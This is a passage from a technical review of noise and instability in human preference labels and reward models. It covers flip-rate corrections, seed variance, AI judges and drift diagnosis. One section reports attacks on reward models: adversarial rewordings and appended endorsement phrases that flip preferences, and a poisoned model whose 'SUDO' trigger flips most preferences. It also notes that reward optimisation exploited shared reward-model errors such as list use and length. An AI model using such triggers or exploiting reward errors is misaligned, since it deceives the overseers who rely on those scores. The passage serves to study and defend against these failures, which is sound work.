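Softening and subtraction push the model in opposite directions. Suppose the flip rate is 10% and the model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance of being preferred. The ordinary loss pushes the score gap up with a strength of 0.05. Softening pushes it down with the same strength, to keep the model from becoming too confident in a label that may be wrong. Subtraction pushes it up with a strength of 0.175, to undo the shrinkage that flips cause.

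Nishimori and colleagues use a symmetric loss, which does not require knowing the flip rate. The loss for choosing A and the loss for choosing B always add up to the same constant, K. If labels are flipped at random at rate e, an average loss of R becomes (1 − 2e)R + eK, which is lowest for the same scores as before. On the digit task with 20% of labels flipped, one symmetric loss kept accuracy at 86%, compared with 74% for the usual loss. However, symmetric losses recover only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them.

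The advantage was smaller on HH-RLHF. Nishimori and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's answers with reference answers. Flipping 40% of the labels cut ordinary DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% and the symmetric loss's from 85.8% to 82.1%. Softening and subtraction did no better than ordinary DPO, although the researchers gave the subtraction method the true flip rate.

Developers don't know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that it is 5–20% in most real annotation. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, based on 63% agreement between its labels and researchers' judgements. If both sides made random errors at the same rate, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% for each. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset and 48% for another, SHP. Random flips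 at a rate of 48% would shrink each preference's distance from 50–50 to 4% of its original size, so the SHP estimate may include differences of opinion as well as errors.

Xu and colleagues' method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as length. With 40% of labels flipped in their simulation, it was 71% accurate, at least 16 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives. But the simulated flips depended in a regular way on the same kinds of features, which made them easier to learn. The features also stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the method can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that they unfairly favour the shorter answer.

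A bias towards short answers can make other corrections fail too. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) created such a bias by flipping labels and found that Dr.DPO, which gives suspect pairs less weight, did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped. Whatever loss is used, the labels alone can't show whether annotators favour short answers by mistake or because they like them.

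### A second label or a new pair

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once, or 10,000 pairs three times and use the majority vote. If each label is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time. But by the (1 − 2e)² rule for close preferences, three separate labels provide about one and a half times as much evidence as one majority vote, because the vote treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous result. Training on all three labels avoids that loss, but labeling new pairs covers more prompts and kinds of responses.

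*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Its method also estimates each worker's reliability without repeated labels, by comparing the worker's answers with the predictions of a model trained on all the workers' answers.

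In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how often people would prefer one AI answer to another, using either 50,000 pairs labelled once or 5,000 pairs labelled ten times. With the better of two training methods, the model trained on the larger set matched the majority label on 87% of test pairs, compared with 83% for the model trained on the smaller set. The gap was similar for a second language model.

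This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new pairs, because Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the larger set and ordinary fine-tuning for the smaller one. All the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing various personas. On a separate test labelled by people, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored only about 1 point higher than the version fine-tuned to reason before answering.

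Labeling new pairs can partly replace relabeling the same ones, because a reward model shares information between pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with K answers, each compared with all the others. A model that gives each answer a single score can learn that score from the K − 1 pairs that include the answer, while a model that treats each pair separately has only that pair's labels. The upper limit on the first model's error is smaller by a factor that grows with the square root of K. In most chatbot datasets, though, each answer appears in only a few pairs, so the model has to share information through features that answers have in common.

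Evidence from emotion labelling also favours spreading labels across more items. In simulations described in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), this beat concentrating labels on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested. A second label on the same item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Preference labels might behave differently.

More pairs help only if the labels are good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its initial dataset brought almost no improvement. After people and AI models had checked and corrected the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Repeating labels or buying new pairs would not have fixed a bias that all the labels shared.

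Repeats are more valuable in test sets, where label errors distort the measurement. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per pair, trained on one label chosen at random, and tested against the majority. Four labels may be too few to detect small differences between models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters each test item needs for reliable significance tests. When the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety ratings.

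## Instability in the trained reward model

Training a reward model twice on the same labels can produce two models that score answers differently. A team that retrains its model every month could mistake this variation for a change in what annotators want.

### Why the labels leave the scores open

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its accuracy and length. In every training pair, one answer is 1 point higher on both, and annotators choose it 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits that rate with a score gap of about 1.4, so the two weights must add up to that amount, but the labels don't determine how to divide it between them.

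The reward model's final weights depend on its starting weights. The two features, accuracy and length, always differ by the same amount within a pair, so each training step changes both weights equally. A model that starts with a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0 on length ends at 1.0 and 0.4. One that starts with those weights swapped ends at 0.4 and 1.0. The two models make identical predictions on any held-out pair from the same pool, so their held-out accuracy is the same.

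The two models disagree once the pairs change. If a newly trained system writes an answer that is 2 points longer and 1 point less accurate than another, the first model scores it 0.2 lower and the second scores it 1.6 higher. Real features are less tightly linked than in this example, but whenever two features usually occur together, the labels provide little evidence about which one matters.

In a reward model built from a language model, the random seed typically sets the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. The other starting weights come from the pretrained model. Two reward models with equal accuracy can still disagree, even on familiar pairs. For example, if each is right on 71% of the pairs and they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on 58% of them.

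### Twenty-five models with nearly equal accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this instability. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set each copy's starting weights and sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks used human preference labels, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for replies by a helpful assistant.

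The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summaries and 69.2% on held-out replies. The standard deviation across the 25 models was under one percentage point on both tasks. The researchers then had a separate language model write new outputs and checked how often two reward models picked the same output as the best. The table shows the results for the largest models.

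| Outputs to choose from | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| 32 | 32% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

Most developers start every reward model from the same pretrained model, so the "same pretraining" columns better represent ordinary retraining. Even with the same pretraining, changing the fine-tuning seed changed the chosen output for over 40% of prompts when there were 16 outputs to choose from.

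Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a larger set of outputs contains more near-ties for first place, and two models can pick different summaries that are equally good. The scores are a better measure of how much the models differed. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 2.0 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.7 points above. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when the pretraining seed changed. The rest came from errors specific to the model that picked the summary, since picking the highest score favors outputs that the model overrates.

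As Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that one reward model scored highly, different reward models' rankings of those summaries became less correlated, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Reward models with different pretraining agreed least.

### Later evidence on seeds and starting models

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 pairs, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer. The variance across the ten scores averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Constant offsets between the models, which don't affect predictions, could explain part of this spread, but the gap between the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially from model to model.

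Banerjee and colleagues made the ten models by training one, freezing everything except its scoring layer, and attaching nine more scoring layers. All ten shared one internal representation of each answer, which would make them more alike than separately trained models. However, the final training run was short. At its learning rate, 2,060 steps could move each weight by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the random weights such layers usually start with. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the starting weights. The published variances also don't show how often the ten models would have ranked two answers differently.

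Some designs preserve this kind of disagreement on purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a set of scoring networks on one frozen language model to estimate which answers have uncertain scores. One penalty keeps the networks' scores centred on zero so that they can't drift apart by a constant. A second penalty, which weakens as labels accumulate, ties each network to its own random starting weights so that the networks don't all converge on one solution.

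The choice of pretrained model has a more systematic effect than the seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten public reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every possible one-token reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 2.3 achievement words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based models.

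To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same labels and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training and then levelled off. More data reduced it, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The researchers fixed the random seeds, so the size of the gap can't be compared with ordinary variation between seeds, but the same pattern in ten models of different sizes is unlikely to be chance. One-word replies are unlike most of the answers that annotators compare, so the models could learn little about them from the labels.

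Training can erase differences between starting models when the labels are relevant to the behavior being measured. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) kept a response the same, changed the words before it, and measured which version the model preferred. The starting models had different biases, but the reward models trained from them had similar ones. The bias in that case came mainly from training, so using a different starting model would not have removed it.

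### Rewording an answer until the preference flips

Even without retraining, a reward model that always gives the same text the same score may also score a rewording of the same answer differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that the models had ranked correctly. The researchers found the five words or word fragments that most influenced each answer's score, and had GPT-4o reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the preference flipped. The preference flipped for 31% to 53% of pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

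These rates come from a deliberate search for weaknesses rather than from ordinary rewording. If each round had an independent 3.5% chance of flipping a pair, 15 rounds would flip 41% of pairs. The rewording may also have changed things people care about. In one published example, a serious reply to someone who drinks to relax was reworded to begin "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The procedure does not include a check with people that they would still prefer the same answer.

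The corresponding rates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were 28% to 64%. These are harder to interpret because three of the four models had ranked only 14% to 28% of the pairs correctly to begin with, far worse than guessing. The researchers had labelled an answer as the worse one if its text differed enough from a reference answer, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been true but worded differently.

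A second test added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. This flipped the preference in 27% to 76% of the harmlessness pairs. A third test used a model that other researchers had corrupted by poisoning 10% of its training examples. Inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt flipped 92.5% of its preferences.

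The study used sparse autoencoders to detect and repair the flips. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries, and then converts it back. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and nonzero entries in the longer list, so most entries are zero for any given answer, and each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to a single recognisable property.

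For a reward model based on Llama, a classifier using these features told reworded pairs from untouched ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier using the original numbers. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 95% to 73%, so the classifier was probably relying partly on GPT-4o's style.

The researchers tried two repairs, neither of which retrains the reward model. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that became more active, on average, in the altered answers. Residual correction uses all the features to calculate an adjustment to the score. It is trained on examples to restore the right order in altered pairs and leave the other pairs unchanged. The table shows the results on the harmlessness data.

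| Reward model | Flipped by rewording | Repaired by steering | Repaired by correction | Flipped by added phrases | Repaired by steering | Repaired by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama, 8B | 41% | 30% | 21% | 36% | 25% | 81% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 4B | 38% | 44% | 33% | 33% | 61% | 95% |
| Beaver, 7B | 53% | 26% | 65% | 76% | 39% | 100% |
| Poisoned model, 7B | 31% | 35% | 27% | 27% | 50% | 92% |

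Correction worked well against added phrases, which leave an obvious trace. With the Llama-based model, it repaired 81% of flips, and still repaired 69% when the phrases used a new vocabulary. Steering worked best against the "SUDO" trigger, where it repaired 95% of flips.

The results for rewording are much weaker than they look. In the poisoned model, suppressing 200 randomly chosen features repaired 34.8% of the flips, and suppressing the features the method picked repaired 35.4%. The search for rewordings stopped as soon as a preference flipped, which probably left many pairs so close to a tie that almost any disturbance could flip them back.

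Correction can also introduce errors. For the Llama-based model, it repaired 21% of the reworded pairs but reversed 6% of the correct rankings on untouched pairs. On similar pairs, it would fix more rankings than it broke only if rewording had flipped at least 23% of them. This calculation may somewhat understate the benefit, because the test left out pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly, and the correction might have fixed some of those. The model's score on a broader benchmark barely changed.

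Less targeted changes to the text also lower accuracy. *reWordBench* (2025) applied 28 transformations to an existing benchmark and found that accuracy fell substantially across reward models, enough to change which ranked highest. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other transformations. However, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that some of the transformations, such as converting text to speech and back, may alter the meaning.

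### Training a new agent on an old reward

A learned reward may work for the agent trained alongside it but fail when used to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a reward model and using it to train a second agent from scratch. The labels came from a simulated annotator with fixed preferences and Bradley-Terry noise, so changing preferences couldn't have caused any failure.

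In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labels the same. More training made the first agent better but the second agent worse. The researchers suggest that the better-trained agent produced mostly good movements for the annotator to compare, so the reward model learned little about poor ones. A new agent starts with poor movements and needs a reward model that scores the slightly better ones higher.

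The reward model failed in a different way on a simpler task, in which an agent moved around two rooms joined by a doorway and earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent usually stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places there a high score by mistake. A new agent trained on this reward model could learn to seek out those places. Some new agents earned almost nothing, while others did better than the first agent.

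When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Suppose the outer room has 100 places whose true value is zero, and a model's errors there have a standard deviation of 1. The highest mistaken score would typically be about 2.5. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce it to about 1.1. An agent that earns 2 for staying inside would therefore leave under the single model but not under the average.

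Both tasks are very simple, and longer training of the first agent did not significantly increase failures in the grid-like one, so the two failures may have different causes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related problem with language models when it used 17 reward models to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. Reward models built on a different starting model from the one being trained often failed to improve it, even when they had top benchmark scores. The benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N sampling much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. A developer who reuses an old reward model and gets poor results therefore can't assume that people's preferences have changed.

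### AI judges that disagree with themselves

Many projects now replace annotators with a language model, called a judge, that reads two answers and writes a verdict. The judge generates its verdict one token at a time, usually with some random sampling, so its verdict on the same input can vary between runs. A reward model with a scoring layer calculates its score directly, so repeated runs on the same text differ only by tiny rounding errors.

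Turning off sampling doesn't fully remove this instability. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The judge compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed 32% of the time on average, a little less than if each pair had split eight to two. Across all 50 pairs, two runs disagreed 6.4% of the time. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs, because a few changes on close pairs rarely alter a total.

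Other measurements range from near-perfect agreement to about the human level. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs was 0.93 to 0.99 for 13 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, including 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.93 for GPT-5.4. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found values of 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench with three other judges. The best of these gave the same judgement in all three runs on 61% of cases, so two runs agreed on between 61% and 74% of cases on average. That range includes the 68% of preferences that people repeated in the small memory study. The two papers used different models, and perhaps different instructions and scales, so a project needs to measure its own judge in its own set-up.

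*Reliability without Validity* reports that the small model Qwen 3 8B gave more consistent verdicts on repeated comparisons than any other judge listed. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of pairs from a harder benchmark. On the harder benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as consistent across repeats, and swapping the order changed only 2% of its verdicts.

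A project can reduce the random part by running the judge several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates from 29 tasks that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. A judge that gave its usual verdict 73% of the time would need 11 runs. Averaging over many items also helps, but not always enough to separate similar systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range of scores across models, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

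*ActiveUltraFeedback* avoids sampling ratings. It has a language model rate each answer from 1 to 5, then averages the five digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 5, the rating is 4.4, whereas a sampled rating would switch between 4 and 5. The judge then works much like a scoring model, though any bias in its probabilities remains.

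### What averaging several models fixes

Averaging reward models reduces the errors that differ between them. If each model's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

s² × (c + (1 − c) / k)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 77%, and adding more models can't reduce it below 71%.

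Eisenstein and colleagues compared summaries that a reward model chose from 64 candidates with ordinary summaries from the same system. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with the average of five that did not. A larger reward model trained on the same labels judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Averaging also did better on both summarisation and a second task when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge, but the benefit of different pretraining was significant only for summaries. Pretraining five models is far too expensive for most projects.

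Developers can instead be cautious where the models disagree, for instance by using the lowest score or the median. They first have to make the models' scores comparable. Suppose one model scores two answers at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 10 and 11. The lowest score for each answer always comes from the first model, so the second model's opposite preference has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the scores in each training pair centred near zero. The plain average usually worked as well as the more cautious methods, or better.

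Banerjee and colleagues' method penalises a system more heavily for moving towards answers on which the reward models disagree. In their example with three possible answers, optimising the estimated scores alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and allowing for the uncertainty reduced this to 0.15%. The calculation assumes that errors on different answers are independent and that the developer knows how large they tend to be.

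Combining reward models does not help when they all make the same mistake. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data for the helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists, so the labels showed no preference for lists themselves. After reinforcement learning against the average of five separately pretrained reward models, about half of the system's replies contained lists. Three of the five models produced the same result when used alone. Similarly, training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. The models all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement would not have prevented them.

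## How a study can tell the causes apart

When a reward model becomes less accurate on later labels, the annotators, the pairs and the training run may all have contributed. A project can separate these causes reliably only if it plans to before labelling begins, because it can't later collect the early answers it needs for comparison.

### Controls to plan in advance

Hidden repeats measure how often annotators agree with themselves. A project needs repeats both within and between sessions, because low agreement within sessions suggests randomness, while lower agreement between sessions than within them suggests change. Suppose an annotator chooses answer A 80% of the time in the first session and 60% of the time in the last. Two answers from the first session match 68% of the time, two from the last match 52%, and one from each match 56%. Agreement within sessions therefore averages 60%,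 4 percentage points higher than agreement between them. This gap always equals the square of the change in the choice probability, here 0.2².

Because the change is squared, small changes are very hard to detect. Even for this 4-point gap, a project would need about 2,400 repeats of each kind. Memory can also raise agreement within a session, so repeats in the same session should be far apart. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation benchmark, spread five repeated items through each survey, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons only after three days.

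Each annotator should see the pairs in a different random order. If everyone judged the same pairs last, a drop in consistency at the end of the session could come from tiredness or from those pairs. If an algorithm chooses questions using earlier answers, the order can't be fully random, but the project can still insert some pairs at random positions.

Those inserted pairs can come from a fixed reference set, which the project chooses at the start and never uses for training. If a frozen model becomes less accurate on this set, pair shift can't be the cause. Apart from the hidden repeats, each annotator should see a reference pair only once, or they may recognise it.

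New annotators can help separate fatigue from difficulty. If a frozen model predicts newcomers' labels on late-stage pairs as badly as it predicts veterans' labels, the difficulty of the pairs is probably the cause. The newcomers should also label the reference set, in case their tastes differ from the veterans'. Ideally, the project would recruit everyone at once and choose at random who starts late. Having many people judge each pair, as in the 50-person labels for the simulated walker, doesn't replace this comparison, because a majority vote can pool newcomers with veterans.

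The last two controls need no extra people. Training the reward model with several random seeds measures retraining variation. Simulating an annotator whose rule and choice scale stay constant measures estimation error. Similarly, two models fitted to a perfectly consistent participant in the kidney study would still disagree on some pairs. Because the simulated annotator doesn't change, any drop in the simulation must come from the pairs or the limited training data.

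### A worked example

Suppose a team trains a reward model on labels from the first week and freezes it. The model matches 78% of held-out labels from that week but only 70% of labels from the eighth week. Over the same period, sessions grow from half an hour to an hour.

The team retrains the model with nine other seeds. The ten models average 77% on the first-week labels and 70% on the eighth-week labels, so one point of the original drop came from a lucky training run. The team then asks veterans and newcomers to label both the reference set and the latest pairs, with the newcomers working in half-hour sessions. The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models.

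| Annotators in the eighth week | Reference set | Eighth-week pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 77% | 73% |
| Veterans | 75% | 70% |

The models predict the newcomers' labels on the reference set as well as they predicted the veterans' labels in the first week, so the newcomers are a reasonable substitute for the veterans as they were then. The new pairs lower the models' accuracy by 4 points among newcomers, and the change in the veterans lowers it by 2 points on the reference set.

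The simulated annotator helps explain the 4-point loss. Suppose the option its rule favours matches its noisy labels 3 points less often on the new pairs, and a model trained on those labels loses 4 points. Three of those points come from closer pairs, and even a perfect model would lose them. The fourth is estimation error on unfamiliar pairs. However, the team has to choose the simulated annotator's scores, and if it takes them from the reward model, the simulation will share that model's mistakes.

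To explain the veterans' 2-point shortfall, the team looks at when the veterans gave each label. On the reference set, the models match 76% of the veterans' labels from the first half hour and 74% from the second. Without the decline during the session, the average would be 76% instead of 75%, so fatigue accounts for one point. The other point was already missing when the session began. If veterans still agree with themselves within sessions but often contradict their first-week answers, their criteria have probably changed.

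### When the parts do not add up

The training run accounts for 1 of the 8 points, the pairs for 4 and the veterans for 2, which leaves 1 unexplained. This last point appears only when veterans judge the new pairs. It could arise, for example, if the new answers are longer and tired veterans stop reading before the end.

The effects of different causes can also overlap, so that their separate effects add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose the score gap in every pair falls from 2 to 0.5 while tiredness halves the choice scale. The best possible accuracy falls from 88% to 56%, a drop of 32 points. The closer pairs alone would lower it by 26 points and tiredness alone by 15, which adds up to 41. The sum is larger than the actual drop because people are already close to guessing on the closer pairs, so tiredness lowers their accuracy less.

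*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a drop between simultaneous causes using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have occurred. In the worked example, the new pairs lower the result by 4 points if they come before the change in the veterans and by 5 if they come after it, so their share is 4.5 points. The veterans' share is 2.5. The shares add up to the whole drop, but fixing one cause may not recover exactly its share. Replacing the veterans while keeping the new pairs would recover 3 points.

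If every label were independent, the team would need about 7,000 labels from each group to reliably detect the 2-point difference on the reference set. Detecting the 1-point interaction would take about 60,000 labels in each of the table's four cells.

A project without a reference set can try to reconstruct one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes an employment prediction model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper divides such a drop into three parts: more of the hard cases already present in training, different outcomes for the same kinds of case, and unfamiliar cases. Its method trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then gives the most weight to cases the classifier can't confidently place. Comparing the model's errors on these shared cases between the old and new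 data isolates the change in outcomes.

For preference data, this method could distinguish the effect of new pairs from the effect of changed answers to similar pairs. It could not distinguish fatigue from a change of criteria, because both alter the answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between harder cases and unfamiliar ones can be somewhat arbitrary.

### What choices alone cannot reveal

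Even a perfect version of this design would leave a problem if it recorded only choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that comparisons generally can't separate what people value from what they notice. The argument uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the score difference. Xing replaces this with:

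log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The value is what the annotator would conclude after considering all the relevant information. Attention works like a choice scale that can differ from pair to pair, and the default covers influences such as a habit of choosing the first answer. Suppose there is no default. The annotator chooses A 55% of the time if A is better by 0.2 and attention is 1, and also if A is better by 2 but attention is only 0.1 because the difference is a subtle factual error. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden".

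Any option values and attention levels can reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly if the default for each pair is set to the observed log odds minus attention times the value difference. The data therefore cannot rule out any set of values. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any values that put the more popular option ahead in every pair still fit if attention for each pair is set to the log odds divided by the value difference.

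Collecting more labels would make estimates of the choice probabilities more precise but wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Repeating comparisons or adding new annotators wouldn't remove it either, since the new annotators may miss the same hidden error. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by adding assumptions, such as equal attention to every pair, but they can't fully test those assumptions with choices alone.

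Uneven attention can also make a Bradley-Terry model rank options wrongly. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People easily notice that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than C, so they choose B over C 88% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time. They also choose A over B 60% of the time, so the majority picks the better option in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which puts B first.

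If each option had a single score, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, but in this example they add up to 2. Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The test left out ties and chatbots that were rarely compared, which left 15,001 of the 57,477 votes, covering 74 pairs of chatbots. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where every chatbot had a single score and only sampling noise produced cycles. A share that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

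The result is good evidence that single scores don't fit these votes exactly, but weak evidence about attention. The votes come from many people and prompts, and Xing notes that combining them can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. The excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort, but that result was not statistically significant, and math prompts showed no excess. The misfit was also tiny, roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for excess cycles fell just short of significance.

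### Strain shared across annotators

Many annotators' preferences may also shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful work could cause this, for example by leading people under sustained strain to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain altered the preference labels used to train a particular model.

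Averaging more labels would not remove such a shift. Suppose annotators are otherwise evenly divided between two answers, but those under strain choose the more comforting one 15 percentage points more often. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, then however many labels the project collects, the comforting answer's overall share rises from 50% to 53% and the fitted score gap rises by 0.12. Reinforcement learning could amplify this. In the paper's formula for an ideally trained system, with a penalty of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, that gap would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

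Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent people. Averaging would not remove the bias even if annotators answered independently, because the correlation doesn't cause it.

Standard tests of a reward model could miss the problem. If the test labels come from the same strained annotators, a model that has learned the shift in their labels will look more accurate. High agreement between annotators would not rule out the problem either.

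Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their hypothesis would gain support if labels drifted with time on task or recent exposure to distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions, and would lose support if those controls removed the drift. Their proposed pilot study measures the emotional style of chatbots' answers, so it can't show whether strained annotators caused that style. A more direct test would use the random question order in projects where annotators already judge distressing material. Researchers could compare annotators' labels on neutral reference pairs that happen to follow many distressing prompts with their labels on those that follow few. This would detect short-term effects but not strain that builds up over months.

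### Missing records and what to add

Researchers can rarely run these tests on public data. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing information needed to measure how common unstable preferences are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, say that timestamps are often available, but that datasets don't reliably include annotator identifiers. Records of breaks, workload, earlier assignments and exposure to distressing content are usually missing.

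Some datasets do report how much each person contributed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each. That is little more than one session of the kidney experiments, so even with complete records, researchers could learn little about long-term change in a typical annotator.

Recording response times takes little extra effort. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help to separate close pairs from clear ones. They may not help when people miss a difference, because someone who overlooks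 a factual error can answer quickly.

Response times were less useful with real preference labels. *ResponseRank* compared times only within each annotator's own answers, because some people are faster than others, but using the times still did not improve the reward model. The annotators had to rate and justify their preferences, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing. Using agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

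Records of what people read give more direct evidence of what they noticed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that 300 people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. People often skipped the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. Those who disagreed with each other read more slowly on average than those who agreed, but they read about the same share of the words. Each person judged only ten pairs, so the study can't show whether people skip more as they tire. A longer version could, although some pilot participants complained that the mouse slowed them down.

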